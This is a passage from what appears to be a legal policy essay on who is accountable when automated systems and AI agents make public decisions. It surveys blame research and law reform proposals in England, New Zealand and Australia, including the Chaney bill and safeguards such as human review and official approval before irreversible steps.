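Blycha and colleagues similarly argue that, in law, nothing ties an agent's act to a responsible person when the agent acts, and that courts work out who is responsible slowly and only afterwards. They call this the "legal attribution gap" and propose a registry that would tie each agent to a legal person. They are promoting their own system for doing this, so they have an interest in the gap seeming large.

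Public lawyers can reply that an office holder always has to explain and defend how the office's powers are used, even when not to blame for it. Private law can be just as strict with companies that use AI. Air Canada argued in 2024 that its chatbot was responsible for wrongly telling a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him.

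That reply is convincing for explanations and court orders, which don't depend on anyone having been at fault, but less so for misfeasance and crime. If every official acted reasonably and the agent still ruined the owner's business, there may be nobody to punish, and perhaps there should not be. This problem is older than AI, since large organisations have always made mistakes to which dozens of people contributed a little. A government can reduce the problem by making particular people responsible for approving and monitoring each system, as Finland has done by law.

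The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that human operators will be blamed when automated systems they had little control over fail. She calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An overloaded caseworker who signs AI-drafted refusals is in that position, because senior people chose the system and set the workload.

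Spotlight on Corruption's *Spotlight welcomes duty of candour* found that 2% of publicly identifiable convictions for misconduct in public office involved senior office holders, while 92% involved junior and mid-level staff. This suggests that the offence has rarely reached the people who would decide to buy an AI system. It does not show that courts punish juniors for their superiors' decisions, because many of the junior and mid-level staff were police and prison officers who had committed sexual offences. The new Bill offers junior staff some protection against a charge of misleading the public, because acting on a manager's direction makes it less likely that their conduct was seriously improper.

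### Whom people blame

Ministers would have a political reason to use AI for unpopular decisions if voters blamed the machine, but experiments give only limited support to the idea that voters would. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked people about bail decisions that involved either a human or an AI system. Participants blamed the two to similar degrees for the same task and expected both to justify their decisions. But they assigned humans more responsibility in other senses, such as a duty to ensure that things went well.

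People may blame an AI system without excusing the official who used it. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested this in survey experiments with representative American samples, in which a judge either followed or rejected an algorithm's advice and the result was bad. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants overall did not blame judges less for following the advice or more for rejecting it. Advice from an algorithm made no more difference than advice from other sources. Participants did blame judges more when they thought the judge had used the algorithm to abdicate responsibility.

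Research on cars gives more support to Elish's worry. Awad and colleagues (2020) showed participants descriptions of crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, and when both had, they blamed the human more. A caseworker who fails to catch an AI system's error is in a similar situation, though people may judge an official differently from a driver in a fatal crash.

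Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied trust by showing people in the United Kingdom descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions made with or without AI. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but made participants feel that citizens had less control. Trust and the sense of control both fell sharply when the descriptions stressed that officials could not understand the system, that they could no longer manage without it, or that people had no way to challenge it. A minister who introduces an AI agent may therefore gain popularity while the agent works, and lose it when somebody like the coach owner asks for an explanation that the department cannot give.

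## Laws proposed to authorise or limit automated official decisions

A coach owner who challenged an AI agent's cancellation of his licence would have to rely on cases about requisitioned factories, dockers and gravel pits. Law reformers in Britain, New Zealand and Australia are considering whether legislatures should set clearer rules on when an office holder may use a machine.

### Two law commissions

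The Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that recommends changes to the law, suggested automated decision-making as a project in 2021. It paused its planning in 2023, while the government focused on other priorities, and resumed after the 2024 election. Its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform*, published in September 2025, includes the project.

According to the programme, no specific legal framework governs the state's use of automated decisions. Basic questions "remain unanswered", including whether a public body may lawfully use such a system to carry out a particular statutory function. The commission says this is because public law developed to hold human officials to account. It also considers judicial review poorly suited to examining automated decisions, and calls developing a coherent framework "the most significant current challenge in public law".

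Parliament has partly settled whether authority over benefits and tax decisions can be delegated to computer programs, at least for programs that apply fixed rules. The law is least certain under the many Acts that give a power to a minister and do not mention computers.

The Law Commission will first study how far public law helps or obstructs automation, and which important government systems face legal barriers. It will then look for general solutions and work with individual departments on specific systems. It might recommend an overarching legal framework, separate reforms for individual departments, or only a guide to best practice. A guide would be the quickest to produce, but it could not give a department a power it lacks under its legislation. The commission's *Business Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) lists the project among 20 under way in April 2026 and sets no date for a report.

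Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a bill to make public authorities assess the impact of their automated systems and meet transparency standards. The bill reached its third reading in the House of Lords in February 2025 (UK Parliament, *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*, 2025), but it had not become law by May 2026. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and urged the government to act immediately.

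New Zealand's justice minister asked the country's Law Commission for a similar review in April 2026. In *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026), the commission's president, Mark Hickford, says that if each agency assesses its own legal risk, some may automate badly and expose the government to claims, while others may avoid useful systems out of "unnecessary risk aversion".

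Under its terms of reference, the New Zealand Law Commission will consider whether and when automated decisions need legislative authority. If they do, it will consider how a legislature should provide that authority, both in new statutes and for existing powers. It will also consider whether the same rules should apply to systems that only advise officials, and whether Māori need specific protections, including over their data. It may recommend exceptions for public safety or national security, but will not rule on the legality of particular systems. The commission plans to consult the public in 2027 and report by mid-2028. The government will then decide whether to act, so any legislation is probably at least two years away.

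### Australia's rule for drafters

In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) advises agencies requesting federal bills that an automated system needs express legislative authority to make administrative decisions under legislation. Agencies must consult the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a clause granting this authority, and should take its advice if the decision may involve discretion or evaluation. The guidance's examples of such decisions include whether to grant a licence, whether someone is a fit and proper person and whether to begin an investigation.

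An earlier version of the guidance, by the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025), noted that parliamentary scrutiny committees generally expect the Act itself to identify which decisions a system may make. It also suggested that agencies consider not automating some functions, such as reviewing other decisions. The guidance is not official policy, and Parliament can ignore it. Two disputes in 2026 showed how much discretion it leaves.

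One bill concerned funding for older people's care at home. Since November 2025, assessors have had to enter their findings into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which assigns each person a level of support. Assessors could not override the result, even when the tool assigned a lower level to someone whose health had worsened. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed the bill, which required the tool to support assessors' professional judgment and not replace it. By September the government had conceded that assessors could override results, but only those that were "clearly incorrect", according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026).

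The other dispute concerned the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for disabled people. A government bill to reform the scheme, as introduced, allowed computers to make "evaluative determinations". Its explanatory memorandum defined these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind. That wording avoids the doubt under the Migration Act about whether the minister can be "satisfied" when a program makes the decision, and it appears to resolve the problem raised by *Pintarich* as well.

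Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that people's most basic rights were at stake and that the bill would make automated decisions harder to review. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) added that the bill narrowed which parts of a person's life the scheme could take into account. Together, these changes would leave a disabled person with unusual needs fewer facts to rely on and possibly no official to consider them.

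### The Chaney bill and the government's framework

Kate Chaney, an independent member of Australia's House of Representatives, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that the bill would carry out the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations for a legal framework on automated decisions and a body to monitor them. Chaney told the House that the government had accepted both three years earlier and implemented neither.

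According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would prohibit unlawful automation and, with specified exceptions, prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments. Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating, tell people when a system had made a decision about them and give a meaningful explanation. For high-risk uses, a human would have to be able to override the system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, would be able to audit systems, and a public register would list them. The information commissioner's office examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed that they did so.

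The bill would regulate automated systems that other legislation permits, but would not authorise them. An agency would need a separate source of power and would also have to meet the bill's conditions. Robodebt supports the choice to regulate rather than authorise. Social security law already had a clause on computer decisions and the debts were still unlawful, so another power to automate would not have helped. But the bill would do little for an agency whose Act does not mention computers, since its officials would still have to guess whether a court would let a machine act for the office holder.

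Chaney's bill is unlikely to pass without government support. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, the task of developing its own framework, having consulted the public on the subject in late 2024 and early 2025. techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026) describes the framework's aim as "fair, accurate and transparent government decision-making", including where agencies use AI. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) records that Rowland's spokesperson, when asked about the bill, said consultations were continuing so that the framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable". The announcement did not settle whether agencies would get a general power to automate or whether discretionary decisions would remain with people, so Chaney's bill is the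 more definite proposal for now.

Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence produced its final report in November 2026. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that it made more than 40 recommendations, on subjects including copyright payments and a new safety regulator. An AI regulator could test the AI systems that agencies buy, but it would not necessarily have authority over systems like Robodebt that do not use AI. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026) points out that most automated decision-making in Australian government does not use AI. The government's existing AI policy does not cover these systems either. The Ombudsman's guide does, but it is voluntary.

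### One authorisation or many

A legislature can authorise automated decisions once for the whole government or separately in each Act. A general clause, like Sweden's, removes doubt about whether departments have this authority. It would spare them what happened to HMRC, which automated decisions for years and then needed a retrospective law. It would also treat citizens consistently. At present, the validity of an automated refusal may depend on whether somebody remembered to ask for a clause when Parliament last amended the Act.

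The main objection to a clause covering every statutory power is that legislators would be approving the automation of decisions they had never considered. Such a clause would apply both to renewing a fishing permit and to detaining a migrant. Parliament could list exceptions, but it would have to think of them all beforehand. Authorising automation one statute at a time requires a minister to explain to legislators why the particular decision is suitable for automation.

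Australia's experience suggests that this scrutiny may achieve less than its supporters hope. Australia authorises automated decisions one Act at a time, yet its Migration Act covers most visa decisions, and the NDIS bill would have let a computer form a state of mind. A government with a majority can usually pass a broad clause. The better argument for separate clauses may be that opponents can fight a specific provision, as disability groups did in 2026.

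These approaches can be combined. Parliament could pass one Act with common safeguards, as Chaney proposes, and still require a separate clause before any office holder's decisions could be automated. That would take more parliamentary time, which is probably why a government with hundreds of old statutes would prefer a general power.

### Discretion or risk

A ban on automating discretion, such as Germany's, makes it fairly clear whether an agency may use a system before the agency spends money on it. The answer does not depend on the agency's own opinion of how dangerous the system is. The ban also keeps a person available to respond to unusual cases.

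Whether a decision is discretionary is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake would do. An official may have discretion to waive a £10 late fee, while a formula that allows no discretion can determine whether a frail person gets help with washing. Chaney suggests that the tools used in aged care may rely on fixed rules rather than AI. A ban on automating discretionary decisions might not have covered them, even though they caused the dispute that led to her bill.

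A graded rule sets safeguards according to the likely harm. Chaney's policy paper suggests treating a use as high-risk if it significantly affects someone's rights (as cancelling a welfare payment does), involves a complex decision, or has little human oversight. Routine Medicare rebates could then continue with few formalities. But if agencies grade their own systems, an agency that wants to deploy one quickly has an incentive to rate it low. Because the test includes human oversight, the agency could lower the rating by adding a reviewer who approves everything.

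Chaney's bill combines a general bar on automating discretionary judgments with stronger controls for high-risk uses. How strict it would be depends largely on the exceptions to the bar. An exception for decisions in the applicant's favour would be fairly easy to defend, because a machine could grant a hardship plea but would have to pass a likely refusal to an official. A broad exception for anything another Act permits would leave the bar with very little effect.

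### A named official and a human decision

The Australian drafting guidance requires a clause to nominate a natural person, by position or title, as ultimately responsible for the decision. In practice the clause usually treats the system's decision as that person's own. The guidance also allows the agency itself to be the nominee if it is a separate legal entity, which weakens the requirement somewhat. Chaney's policy paper instead proposes that a human be accountable for putting the system into use and for how it functions.

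Naming the minister or the head of a department lets courts and citizens know whose decision it was, but is less likely to prevent mistakes, because a departmental secretary who is deemed to have made two million decisions cannot have looked at many of them. Naming the person who runs the system puts responsibility closer to someone who could notice a fault and switch the system off, but that person may be fairly junior and could become one of Elish's "moral crumple zones". A careful drafter would name both, and would give the system's manager an express power to suspend it without asking permission.

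Legislators could also give each person a right to a human decision. Patricia Sparrow, head of Council on the Ageing Australia, wants people to have access to "a real person with authority to review and change" an automated decision. The authority to change the decision is essential, because without it a review may only lead to another run of the same program. According to Chaney, aged care reviewers could not remake a decision. They could only reassess the person and enter the new information into the same program, after a wait of up to 90 days. Under the NDIS changes, even a tribunal could only order the agency to do the same.

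British data protection law provides a right to human intervention after an automated decision, which is much cheaper than having an official decide every case.

The most serious objection is still the cost of reviews. Chaney concedes in her paper that a large number of reviews could burden the government and that some low-risk uses may not need a right of review. One of her constituents worried about appeals "clogging up the system". Relying on people to request a review is also unfair to those who are ill, busy or unable to read the letter, because they are less likely to ask. Nearly 85% of the 761 people who answered Chaney's survey wanted human oversight of all automated decisions, and the rest wanted it for complex ones. The survey covered only her constituency and did not ask respondents to choose between oversight and faster payments, so it shows more about what people would like than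 about what they would give up to get it.

A right to review is most useful alongside checks that do not depend on a complaint. If an official overturns 30 similar refusals, somebody should have a duty to find the other people the system refused for the same reason.

### Whether the proposals cover an AI agent

Most of these proposals were easier to write for a system that receives a file and returns one answer than for an agent that makes a series of choices. When a tax office's debt-collecting agent orders a bank to pay, the order is plainly a decision. The agent's earlier choice to pursue that debtor rather than her neighbour might not count as a decision, even though every later step followed from it.

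New Zealand's terms of reference deal with this most directly. They define "decision" to include actions, omissions and other exercises of public powers or functions, and they explicitly mention agentic AI. The New Zealand Law Commission describes these systems as able to "plan and carry out a series of actions" with limited human supervision. The review could therefore cover every step the debt agent took, though it may well conclude that some steps need no special rules.

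The English Law Commission's project covers decisions that public bodies make using AI with varying degrees of human input, so it is broad enough to include agents. The Commission also asks whether a system may discharge a statutory "function", which suits an agent better than asking whether it may make a decision. An agent might exercise several functions in one morning, and the answer could differ for each.

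The Australian guidance treats a system's outputs as separate items, such as a decision, a recommendation, a summary or a data match. It requires express authority when a system makes an administrative decision. But the Office of Parliamentary Counsel also treats starting an investigation as a decision that involves judgment. On that view, the coach licensing agent would need authority as soon as it decided to investigate the owner's brother-in-law, long before it cancelled anything.

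From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy policies will have to describe certain uses of personal information by computer programs, including some that precede the final decision. techpartner.news' *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation* explains that this duty extends to a program that does something "substantially and directly related" to making a decision. The debt agent's assessment of hardship would probably qualify even if an official signed the final order. The duty only requires disclosure, so it would not stop the agent from carrying out such work.

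Chaney's bill applies to what OPAX calls "significant automated administrative action", and "action" can include much more than a final decision. The bill's controls fit an AI agent less well than its scope does. A power to override works when a result is waiting for approval, as with a proposed care package, but if the agent has already told the bank to pay, the official can only try to get the money back.

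The general bar on automating discretionary judgments is also hard to apply to an agent. If it covers every choice about what to do next, it rules out almost any useful agent, but if it covers only the discretions that a statute expressly grants, the agent may still choose whom to investigate and which records to believe. A drafter could avoid both results by listing the powers an agent may use and requiring an official's approval before any step that would be hard to undo. The debt agent could then search the records and write to the debtor, but it could not send the order to her bank until an official had read her reply and approved the order.
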